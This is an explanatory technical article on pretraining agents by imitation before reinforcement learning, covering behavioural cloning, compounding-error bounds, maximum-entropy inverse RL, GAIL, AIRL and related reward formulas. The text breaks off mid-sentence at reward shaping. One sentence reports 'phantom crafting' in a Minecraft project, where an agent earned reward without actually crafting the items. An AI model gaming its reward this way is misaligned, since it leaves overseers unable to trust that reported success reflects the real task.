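# Imitation-based pretraining before reinforcement learning with true rewards

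## The two-stage procedure and the ideas it rests on

Imitation-based pretraining prepares an agent (a program that chooses actions one after another) for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. The agent first learns to copy recordings of a person or program that already does the task well. It then practises the task itself and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the task's reward. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes this order as standard practice in fields from robotics to language. The Go program AlphaGo was an early success. Its developers first trained its network to copy human play and then improved it with reinforcement learning (Mu and Su, 2023, *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*).

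### A small task and its vocabulary

In a simple example, an agent must get through a corridor of ten rooms, each with four doors. One door leads to the next room, and the other three lead to dead ends, where the attempt stops. The agent earns one point only for going through the right door of the tenth room. It sees the rooms through a camera, in changing light, so memorising ten pictures is not enough.

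The agent's current room is the state, and the door it takes is the action. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The point at the end is the true reward, which the task itself supplies and people use to score the result. This reward may still differ from what the task's designers want.

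The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point scored on the tenth step gives a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

A critic is a network that estimates future reward and guides updates to the policy. For a policy that picks the right door 80% of the time, an accurate critic would output 0.8 in the tenth room, 0.58 in the ninth and 0.04 in the first. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely.

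The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t), counting steps from t = 0.

A flawless demonstrator has an occupancy of 0.39 on "tenth room, right door", and the 80% policy has 0.04. A policy's expected return is the sum of each state-action pair's occupancy times its reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under any reward that depends only on states and actions, so some imitation methods try to match occupancy rather than single actions.

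### The procedure

1. Collect demonstrations: recorded sequences of states and actions from a person or agent that does the task well. They usually carry no reward labels, and sometimes not even actions. For a Minecraft agent, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, had about 70,000 hours of online video without key presses. They trained a separate model on 1,962 hours of logged play to fill in the missing actions.
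2. Train an imitator on the demonstrations, either by predicting the recorded actions or by training against a classifier that tries to tell the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's.
3. Check the imitator by running it in the task and scoring whole episodes.
4. Fine-tune it. The imitator becomes the initial policy, and reinforcement learning on the true reward takes over. In robotics that reward is often a bare 1 for success and 0 otherwise, as in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026).
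5. Compare the result with baselines, at least the imitator without fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from a random start.

The third step matters because the held-out error from supervised training can be badly misleading. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a drone policy on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight in a simulator. The policy's median error on held-out expert frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. Its inputs included the last velocity command, and because the next command in expert flight is nearly the same as the last one, the network had learned to repeat it. Replacing the camera image or the goal with one from another frame changed the output by 0.01 metres per second, while replacing the last command changed it by 0.85.

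The error figure can also make a policy look worse than it is. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies for simulated robot arms and saw validation loss climb while task success generally held steady or rose. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss performed substantially worse than the last one, so using the loss to decide when to stop would have ended training too early. Baker and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Minecraft, where loss on their contractors' recordings began rising after seven passes through the data with no visible decline in play.

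### Why a head start helps when reward is rare

An agent that guesses picks the right door with probability 1/4 in each room. It gets through all ten with probability (1/4)¹⁰, about once in a million episodes, and every other episode returns 0. Reinforcement learning works by comparing returns, and a long run of zeros offers nothing to compare. An imitator that is right 80% of the time in each room succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, about once in nine episodes. A thousand episodes then contain roughly 107 successes, and the algorithm can make the actions that led to them more likely. Further gains per room pay off quickly:

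| Chance of the right door in each room | Chance of passing all ten | Episodes per success |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | about 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 9.3 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 1.7 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 1.1 |

In Minecraft, an agent already facing a tree must take 60 attack actions in a row to collect a single log. Baker and colleagues estimate a random policy's chance of doing this at 1 in 2⁶⁰. They set the agent the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, which usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The agent was rewarded for each item along the way, but reinforcement learning from a random start still earned almost nothing, because even the first item was too hard to get through random actions. A policy cloned from video, cloned again on footage of the early game and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning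 made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and a diamond one in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal made them in 57% and 12%, respectively.

Theorists call the corridor the combination lock. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), one of two actions moves the agent along a chain and the other ends the episode, so a learner that does not adapt its exploration must guess the whole sequence at once. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same construction to show that ε-greedy exploration (taking the action that looks best, and occasionally a random one) can need a number of samples exponential in the length of the task. The paper's own method needs only polynomially many when it has help from an existing policy that reaches the right states.

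That guarantee depends on a constant C, the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often the best policy reaches a state at a given step to how often the helping policy does. In the corridor, the 80% imitator reaches the tenth room with probability 0.8⁹, so C is about 7.5. In a corridor of a hundred rooms, it would be nearly four billion. Imitation at a fixed accuracy makes the exponential growth much slower but does not remove it, so longer tasks need more accurate imitators.

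The comparison with blind guessing also somewhat overstates the advantage of imitation. If every right door earned a point, a guesser would find the first one in four tries on average and could learn the corridor room by room. Even with a single point at the end, an agent that kept a list of the doors that had failed would need at most 31 episodes, since each failure rules out one of 30 wrong doors. Uchendu and colleagues grant that more careful exploration methods like this are efficient in theory, but object that these methods need an estimate of the agent's own uncertainty, which is hard to get from a neural network that works from images.

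Imitation pretraining gives reinforcement learning no head start if the initial policy never tries an action that success requires. Coverage is the degree to which the initial policy gives non-negligible probability to such actions.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding errors

Behavioural cloning is supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. The usual loss, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives for policies that output probabilities, is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

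L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(a | s) over the recorded pairs (s, a),

where θ stands for the network's weights. A recorded action to which the policy gives probability 0.8 adds 0.22 to the average; one to which it gives 0.25 adds 1.39. When the states are few enough to list in a table, the solution is simple counting. If the demonstrator took the left door on eight of ten visits to a room, the clone takes it with probability 0.8. For a state that never occurs in the demonstrations the data give no guidance, and Wagenmaker and colleagues let the clone choose uniformly at random there.

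Those missing states are a weakness because training covers only the states that the demonstrator visited, while at run time the clone's own actions determine where it goes. One mistake can take it to an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) present a short argument, due to Ross and Bagnell, that bounds the resulting loss. Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, an episode lasts H steps, and the clone errs with probability ε at each step. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the clone never recovers, it loses at most the remaining H − t + 1 points. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most about εH², and never more than H.

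Suppose the corridor gave one point per room and the clone erred 1% of the time. On average, the clone would lose about 0.5 of 10 points in a ten-room corridor and about 37 of 100 in a hundred-room corridor, so ten times the length would lead to about seventy times the loss. If each mistake lost only the point for its own room, the average losses would be 0.1 and 1.

The error rate ε itself depends on how many demonstrations there are. Combining the two gives the standard bound, which Wagenmaker and colleagues take from Rajaraman and colleagues:

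J(demonstrator) − E[J(clone)] ≲ H² S log T / T

J is the expected total reward of an episode, E averages over the possible sets of demonstrations, and ≲ means that the inequality holds up to a constant factor. H is the horizon, or the number of steps per episode, and doubling it quadruples the bound. S is the number of states, and doubling it doubles the bound because the demonstrations have to show what to do in each state. T is the number of demonstrated episodes. The bound shrinks slightly less than proportionally as T grows, so going from 100 to 1,000 episodes cuts it by a factor of about 6.7.

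The S/T factor comes from states that the demonstrations miss. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state, its clone can err only in those missed states, and their total probability at any given step is at most of order S/T. The H² factor arises because the clone can err at any step, and an error can reduce its reward for the rest of the episode. The logarithm enters when the demonstrator sometimes varies its actions at random.

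No method that learns from demonstrations alone can improve on this in general. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that every such method has a loss of order H²S/T (or H, if that is smaller) on some task. This worst case is the same even if the learner can question the demonstrator during its own runs.

The worst case, however, allows a separate, unrelated policy for each time step, whereas in practice one network usually serves all of them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the single-network case for cloning with the logarithmic loss above. If the demonstrator acts without randomness, the lost reward grows only linearly with H when every step gives a reward, and it does not grow with H when the total reward stays within a fixed range, as with the single point at the end of the corridor. In experiments that cloned experts on a simulated walking robot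 and an Atari game, the gap to the expert stayed flat or narrowed slightly as episodes got longer. The theoretical result assumes that the network can represent the demonstrator's policy and that the set of candidate policies does not become richer as H grows. If the demonstrator acts randomly, the quadratic growth can return. The H² bound therefore shows what can happen, but it is a poor forecast for any particular system.

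Researchers don't yet know how much compounding errors explain the failures seen in practice. On two simulated manipulation tasks, Park and Levine found that policies choosing a fresh action at every step failed almost completely, even with unlimited new demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time worked. This fits the theory, because fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to build up. But they also cite a result that does not fit. Lazzati and colleagues found that a policy that chose at every step, but from an older observation, did as well as one that committed to several actions.

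### From copying to rewards and discriminators

Even a clone that makes few errors inherits the limits of its data. Mu and Su state the usual rule that an agent that only imitates cannot outperform its demonstrator. A small exception is that if the demonstrator's mistakes are random, the agent can filter them out by always taking the demonstrator's most frequent action. In robotics, demonstrations are typically scarce and imperfect, as *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* notes, and the cloning loss does not reward faster or safer ways of doing the job. The clone often performs much worse than its demonstrator. Baker and colleagues' cloned Minecraft policy made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for their contractors. More demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes would help, but Scherer, Watson and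 colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, point out that the people recording them would have to foresee which mistakes the robot will make. Practice on the true reward avoids this problem because the agent makes its own mistakes and sees how they affect its reward.

Someone who already has a true reward may still want to infer another from the demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning), mainly because the true reward often arrives too rarely to learn from, while a learned reward can score every step. Scherer and colleagues derived such a reward from a cloned policy and used it to fine-tune pi-0.5, a large robot-control model. The fine-tuned model reached at least 90% success on five of six simulated tasks and beat reinforcement learning on the sparse task reward. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement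 Learning* (2026) also turns an imitation policy into a step-by-step reward. It reports faster early learning and fewer safety violations, but final success rates that are only competitive, as would be expected if a learned reward mostly helps early in training. Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, adds that a reward can be simpler to learn than a policy. In a maze, the reward only has to mark the goal, whereas good action choices depend on the distance to the goal from every position. The true reward may also be flawed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes "phantom crafting" in the Minecraft project, where the agent did not actually craft the items it was supposed to make.

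A discriminator provides a different training signal from a cloning loss. It is a classifier trained on state-action pairs from both the demonstrations and the policy's own runs, and it outputs D, the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning to produce behaviour with a high D, as in GAIL and AIRL, the two best-known methods of this kind. The cloning loss is computed only on states from the demonstrations, so in the corridor it has no term for the dead end, which the demonstrator never enters. The discriminator gives the policy's visits to the dead end a low D, which trains the policy to avoid the wrong door that led there. Swamy shows that this kind of interaction can prevent compounding errors where the task allows recovery from a mistake, while methods that never run the policy can suffer the quadratic loss. The drawback is that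 the imitator needs access to the environment from the start and has to explore it. Swamy notes that this requirement long confined inverse reinforcement learning mostly to fairly short tasks with fast, accurate simulators.

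## Training a policy against a discriminator: GAIL and AIRL

GAIL and AIRL both grew out of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. That search requires a sum over every possible episode, which is usually too large to compute, so GAIL and AIRL train a classifier instead.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

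Demonstrations alone do not determine a reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's, so it fits any recording. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and then a sensible reward may not make everything they did optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by treating the demonstrator's behaviour as partly random. They gave each trajectory τ (the sequence of states and actions in one episode) the probability

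P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. This is the form for environments without chance events. Where chance plays a part, the formula also includes the probabilities of the chance events.

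The name comes from entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's averages, such as miles of motorway per trip. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those the averages require. Learning then adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

For example, the corridor of ten rooms has 31 trajectories. One passes all ten rooms, and the other 30 each end at a different wrong door. Suppose the demonstrator succeeds in 90% of episodes, and the learned reward is R for success and 0 for every failure. The probability of success is then exp(R) / (exp(R) + 30), which equals 0.9 when exp(R) is 270, so R is about 5.6 and Z is 300. If the demonstrator never failed, fitting the reward would increase R without limit, so the method needs some restraint on the size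 of the reward.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned how much weight drivers gave to 22 features of a route, such as road type, speed and kinds of turn. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

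Z has only 31 terms in the corridor because a wrong door ends the attempt. If all four doors led to the next room, there would be 4¹⁰ trajectories, or about a million, and each extra room would multiply that by four. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing trajectories by working backwards from the end, computing each state's total from the totals of the states that can follow it. This takes about 40 additions in the ten-room example, but it requires knowing every state and where each action leads. A road map provides both, even with more than 300,000 road segments. A robot that sees through a camera usually has neither. Z also has to be recomputed whenever the reward changes.

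### How the problem became an adversarial game

Z can also be estimated by sampling trajectories from a policy with known probabilities π(τ) and averaging exp(R(τ)) / π(τ) over them. The estimate is poor when the policy rarely produces the trajectories that contribute most to Z. In the corridor, the successful trajectory contributes 270 of the 300 units in Z, but a guessing policy finds it only about once in a million episodes, so an estimate from a thousand episodes would almost certainly miss 90% of Z.

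Guided cost learning (2016) reduces this problem by adding the demonstrations to the samples and improving the policy as it goes. It alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy to earn that reward while keeping its entropy high. This moves the policy towards the distribution exp(R(τ)) / Z, which is both the best one to sample from and the one that imitates the demonstrator.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that this alternation is equivalent to a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces samples such as images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real data. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

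D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)),

where p is the probability of the sample in the real data and q its probability under the generator. In an ordinary GAN, q is unknown and the discriminator has to learn the whole expression. A policy, however, gives its own action probabilities. Finn and colleagues therefore put the policy's π(τ) in place of q and left the discriminator to learn only p, which they modelled with the maximum-entropy formula:

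D(τ) = (exp(R(τ)) / Z) / (exp(R(τ)) / Z + π(τ)).

Ordinary classifier training now performs inverse reinforcement learning. Z can be trained as another parameter of the classifier, because the value that minimises the classification loss is the sampling estimate of Z. At that value, a step that improves the classifier changes R in the same direction as a step that makes the demonstrations more probable. The policy maximises log D − log(1 − D), which equals the learned reward R(τ) minus log π(τ), apart from a constant. The average of −log π(τ) is the policy's entropy, so this is the same objective as in guided cost learning. Finn and colleagues presented the theory without an experiment.

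### GAIL: matching occupancy measures

Someone who only wants an imitator has no need for the reward itself. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked which policy comes out when one first infers a reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and then trains on it. They proved that it is the policy that minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator, and H(π) is the learner's entropy. The function ψ* measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. Its exact form depends on ψ, the penalty that the inference step puts on candidate rewards.

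In this view, the learned reward rises for state-action pairs that the learner visits less often than the demonstrator does and falls for those it visits more often, until their occupancy measures agree. Without a penalty ψ, they agree exactly. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so the learner would then have the demonstrator's policy.

Exact agreement is a bad target when the demonstrations are few. Most state-action pairs in a large environment never occur in the recordings, and an exact match would forbid all of them. Ho and Ermon chose a ψ that leads to a softer objective:

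minimise JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of the two distributions from their average. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and it is zero when p and q are the same. The weight of the entropy term is λ, which Ho and Ermon set to zero on all but one of their tasks.

This divergence is useful because, up to a constant, it equals the best score a classifier can reach when it tries to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. Nobody has to compute the occupancy measures. GAIL alternates between a training step for the discriminator and one for the policy, whose reward is −log(1 − D). For a given policy, the best discriminator is

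D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)).

If a pair makes up 3% of the demonstrator's steps and 1% of the learner's, D is 0.75.

Anyone who implements GAIL from the original paper should check which class the discriminator's output D refers to. Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner, and their policy minimises log D. If D is instead the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator, the same objective is to maximise −log(1 − D). Minimising log D with this second definition would train the policy to look as unlike the demonstrator as possible.

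Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations thinned to about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder physics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the simulated humanoid, it matched the expert on every dataset, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning was better on Reacher, an arm-control task, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

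GAIL reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but it took about as many environment steps as Ho and Ermon had used to train the experts on the true reward. On tasks like these, imitating first with GAIL would save little time for someone with a usable true reward.

GAIL also doesn't produce a reusable reward function. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) points out that as the learner's occupancy measure approaches the demonstrator's, the optimal discriminator's output approaches 1/2 for every state-action pair. A reward computed from that output is then the same for every pair, so it cannot train a new policy.

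### AIRL: a discriminator with a reward inside

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the special discriminator of Finn and colleagues to single steps instead of whole trajectories:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a neural network, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy assigns to action a in state s. Training the discriminator updates f and holds π fixed. Z no longer appears because it is a constant that f can absorb.

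The policy's reward follows in a few lines:

1. The probability that the pair came from the learner is 1 − D = π / (exp f + π).
2. Dividing D by this gives D / (1 − D) = exp f / π.
3. Taking logarithms gives log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π. AIRL uses this as the reward for the policy.
4. Summed over an episode and averaged over many, the reward is the expected total of f plus the expected total of −log π. The second part is the policy's entropy. The policy therefore does maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as its reward.
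5. When the policy equals the demonstrator's policy π_E, the best classifier can only guess, so D = 1/2 everywhere. That requires exp f = π, and hence f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

The reward in step 3 has its sign reversed in the AIRL paper's background section, but it is correct in the paper's algorithm and appendix.

AIRL can end with D = 1/2 everywhere, as GAIL does, and still keep a useful f. The policy's probability is a separate part of the discriminator's formula, so f does not have to become flat when the policy succeeds. Fu and colleagues show that, at the optimum, f equals the demonstrator's advantage function, which gives the value of an action relative to the value of the state and is higher for actions the demonstrator prefers. f therefore rewards acting like the demonstrator in the training environment, and it may fail in a changed one. To separate the demonstrator's goal from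 the environment, they split f into a reward that depends only on the state and a reward-shaping term.

Before the policy matches the demonstrator, f contains a second piece of information. The best discriminator makes f − log π equal to log(ρ_E / ρ_π). Occupancy is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action, so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(d_E(s) / d_π(s)),

where d_E(s) and d_π(s) are the discounted frequencies with which the demonstrator and the learner visit state s. The second term is high in states that the learner visits too seldom and low in states that it visits too often. This term leads a learner that has strayed back towards familiar ground.

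AIRL matches maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning less closely during training than at the end. Fu and colleagues prove that the discriminator's updates are the same as the older method's if the policy is already optimal for the current f. In practice, the policy gets only limited training between changes to f, so the updates match approximately.

### The training loop

1. Collect demonstrations and initialise the policy and the network f.
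2. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
3. Draw equal numbers of state-action pairs from the demonstrations and from these runs. For every pair, including the demonstrator's, compute the current policy's log π(a | s).
4. Train f as a classifier. The loss is −log D for a demonstrator's pair and −log(1 − D) for a learner's pair.
5. Give each step of the learner's runs the reward f(s, a) − log π(a | s).
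6. Improve the policy on these rewards with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
7. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep both the policy and f.

The same loop implements GAIL if D is an ordinary classifier and step 5 uses −log(1 − D). In either version, too much training in step 4 or step 6 can upset the balance between discriminator and policy.

The open-source library imitation contains a maintained version of AIRL. The example in the library's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* trains an agent to balance a pole on a cart, one of the simplest control tasks. It uses 60 demonstrations and updates the discriminator 16 times per round. According to a comment in the code, matching the expert takes two million steps, a hundred times as many as the example runs.

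The library's documentation also requires a demonstrator that acts with some randomness, because the derivation uses the logarithm of each action's probability. If the demonstrator never takes a particular action, that logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite value of f is correct and training would keep pushing f down for that action.

### One state with two actions

The difference between the two methods is easiest to see in a single state that the learner and the demonstrator visit equally often. The demonstrator takes action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2. The learner starts with 0.5 for each. The best discriminator gives D = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62 for action A and D = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29 for action B.

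| | A, learner at 0.5 | B, learner at 0.5 | A, learner at 0.8 | B, learner at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| f | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| AIRL reward, f − log π | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| GAIL reward, −log(1 − D) | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At first, both methods reward action A more than action B, so the learner takes A more often. If it overshoots and takes A with probability 0.9, AIRL's rewards become −0.12 for A and 0.69 for B, and GAIL's become 0.64 and 1.10. Both methods now reward B more, so the learner takes A less often.

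Once the learner matches the demonstrator, each method gives both actions the same reward, 0 in AIRL and 0.69 in GAIL. Only f, which has not changed, still differs between the actions. A new agent trained on GAIL's final reward would have no reason to choose A over B in this state.

A new agent trained on f would prefer A, but how strongly depends on its training objective. If it maximised only f, it would take A every time, because f is higher for A (−0.22) than for B (−1.61). To choose A 80% of the time, as the demonstrator does, the agent must maximise f plus its policy's entropy, with the same weight on entropy as in the derivation. Its best policy then gives each action the probability exp f, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

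### How well the two methods imitate

Fu and colleagues compared AIRL with GAIL and with Finn and colleagues' trajectory-level method, which had not been tested before. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations by an expert policy trained on the true reward, but had no access to that reward. The scores below are mean returns on the true reward over five runs.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
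|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Trajectory-level version | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Random actions | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | – |

The paper reports a score of 988.4 for random actions on Half-Cheetah, which is far above the score of a trained policy. A minus sign is probably missing, so the table omits this score.

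GAIL was ahead on Ant (a four-legged walker), AIRL was ahead on Pendulum and Half-Cheetah, and the two were almost level on Swimmer. Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible. Their table gives no spread across the five runs, so the 120-point gap on Ant could be chance. Recovering a reward as well as a policy did not make the imitation worse on these four tasks, which answers one worry about inverse reinforcement learning. However, these are easy tests of imitation, because the policy is trained and tested in the same environment that produced the demonstrations.

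The trajectory-level version worked only on Pendulum, the simplest task. On Ant it closed about a third of the gap between random actions and the expert, and on Swimmer it was no better than random. In theory it solves the same problem as AIRL, so the failure must come from learning with limited data. Fu and colleagues explain that estimates from whole trajectories have high variance and that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories easily overfits.

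A trajectory-level discriminator overfits because it has so few examples to learn from. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each would give a step-level discriminator 50,000 examples of the demonstrator's behaviour, but a trajectory-level discriminator only 50. Each of those 50 contains thousands of numbers, and a neural network can memorise them all. A discriminator that has done so is of little use for judging which of the learner's attempts came closer to the demonstrator's behaviour.

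The variance comes from adding up many steps, because a trajectory's log π(τ) contains the sum of log π(a | s) over all of them. If log π(a | s) has a standard deviation of about 1 and the steps are independent, the sum over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 32. A shift of only 5 in the sum is enough to move D from 0.5 to above 0.99 or below 0.01, so chance in the learner's actions would move the discriminator's output between almost 0 and almost 1. A single score per episode also doesn't show which steps were good, whereas AIRL scores each step separately.

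### Reward formulas and their divergences

GAIL and AIRL belong to a family of methods that all train a discriminator but differ in how they turn its output into a reward. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) showed that each choice corresponds to a way of measuring the distance between the two occupancy measures, and derived a new method, FAIRL, from the same idea. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) added another, DAIL, found by automated search.

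In the table, ℓ stands for log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(ρ_E / ρ_π) when the discriminator is optimal. It is positive where the demonstrator visits more often than the learner and negative where it visits less often. The last three columns give the rewards in the two-action state, first when the learner chooses each action with probability 0.5 and then after it matches the demonstrator.

| Method | Reward | Divergence | A | B | Either action, after matching |
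|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | ℓ | Reverse KL, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0 |
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| GAIL with log D | log D | One without a common name | −0.49 | −1.25 | −0.69 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ · exp ℓ | Forward KL, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) | −0.75 | 0.37 | 0 |
| DAIL | ½ · D · (1 + tanh ℓ) | None | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

In AIRL's row, a learner that takes each action half the time earns an average reward of (0.47 − 0.92) / 2, or about −0.22. This is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between its action probabilities and the demonstrator's, so raising the average reward to 0 means bringing the divergence down to 0.

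Papers also disagree about GAIL's reward formula. Ghasemipour and colleagues give it as log D, while Chirra and colleagues use −log(1 − D) and list log D as a separate heuristic. Because log D is always negative and −log(1 − D) is always positive, the choice can change what an agent learns in tasks where it can end an episode early.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the learner cannot copy everything the demonstrator does. Suppose the demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, but the learner's policy can only represent directions spread around a single centre. Forward KL heavily penalises leaving out anything the demonstrator does, so the learner spreads over both sides and often drives into the obstacle. Reverse KL heavily penalises doing what the demonstrator never does, so the learner settles on one side, which is safer but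 less varied.

Behavioural cloning also minimises a forward KL divergence, between action probabilities in the demonstrator's states. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore had two possible explanations for the advantage of adversarial methods over cloning. It could come from the direction of the divergence or from matching the states that the demonstrator visits. FAIRL separates the two, because it uses the forward direction and also matches states. With four demonstrations, thinned to every 20th step, the mean returns over three runs were:

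| | Half-Cheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | −62 | 82 | 1804 | 1435 |
| AIRL | 8043 | 6024 | 3979 | 3393 |
| FAIRL | 7924 | 6607 | 4297 | 3379 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, and both did far better than cloning, so matching the demonstrator's states must account for most of the advantage on these tasks. The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of the divergence's direction in general, because these demonstrators did not have several distinct ways of doing the task, as Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge. Cloning may also have done worse here than it usually does. Even with 32 demonstrations, it scored only 872 on Half-Cheetah, whereas Ho and Ermon found that it performed satisfactorily on their version of that task with enough data.

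In the two-action state, FAIRL rewards action B more than A, even though the learner already takes B too often. The formula is correct in that the average reward, −0.19, is minus the forward KL divergence. But reinforcement learning holds the rewards fixed while it updates the policy, so the update makes B more likely and the divergence larger. The reward rises with ℓ only up to ℓ = −1, where the learner visits a pair about 2.7 times as often as the demonstrator does, and then falls. FAIRL can therefore bring a learner closer to the demonstrator's behaviour when it is still far away, but can make the match worse when it is already close.

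This may partly explain why later results for FAIRL were worse. Chirra and colleagues compared the formulas using 16 runs per task and ten demonstrations, again thinned to every 20th step. FAIRL did poorly on simulated robots and MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They suspect the cause is the exponential in its formula, which produces extremely negative rewards where ℓ is large. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on the robots but poorly on the games, where its mostly negative rewards probably encouraged the agent to end episodes early.

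DAIL came from a search in which a language model combined and altered existing reward formulas. In three hours, the search tested 200 candidates by training policies with them on one MinAtar game, Space Invaders, and kept the candidates whose policies behaved most like the demonstrator. On that game, DAIL's normalised return was 12.5% higher than GAIL's. DAIL also did better than the older formulas on the other MinAtar games and on most measures for the robots. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are close to 0 for behaviour that looks random, which Chirra and colleagues believe makes training steadier. Because DAIL does not correspond to a divergence, there is no proof that a policy trained with it will end up matching the demonstrator.

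DAIL's lead over GAIL also depends on how the discriminator is trained. On three MinAtar games, with scores scaled so that random play is 0 and the expert is 1, DAIL scored 0.85 and GAIL 0.73 when the discriminator's training included a penalty on steep gradients. Without any such regularization, GAIL scored 0.85 and DAIL 0.80.

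## Testing whether the learned reward is the demonstrator's reward

Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a learned reward can produce a good imitator and still differ from the demonstrator's. The difference does little harm in the original environment, but it matters when someone reuses the reward after the environment or the robot's body has changed. Rewards that produced the same behaviour before the change can then produce different behaviour.

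### Reward shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described the best-known family of such rewards in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add

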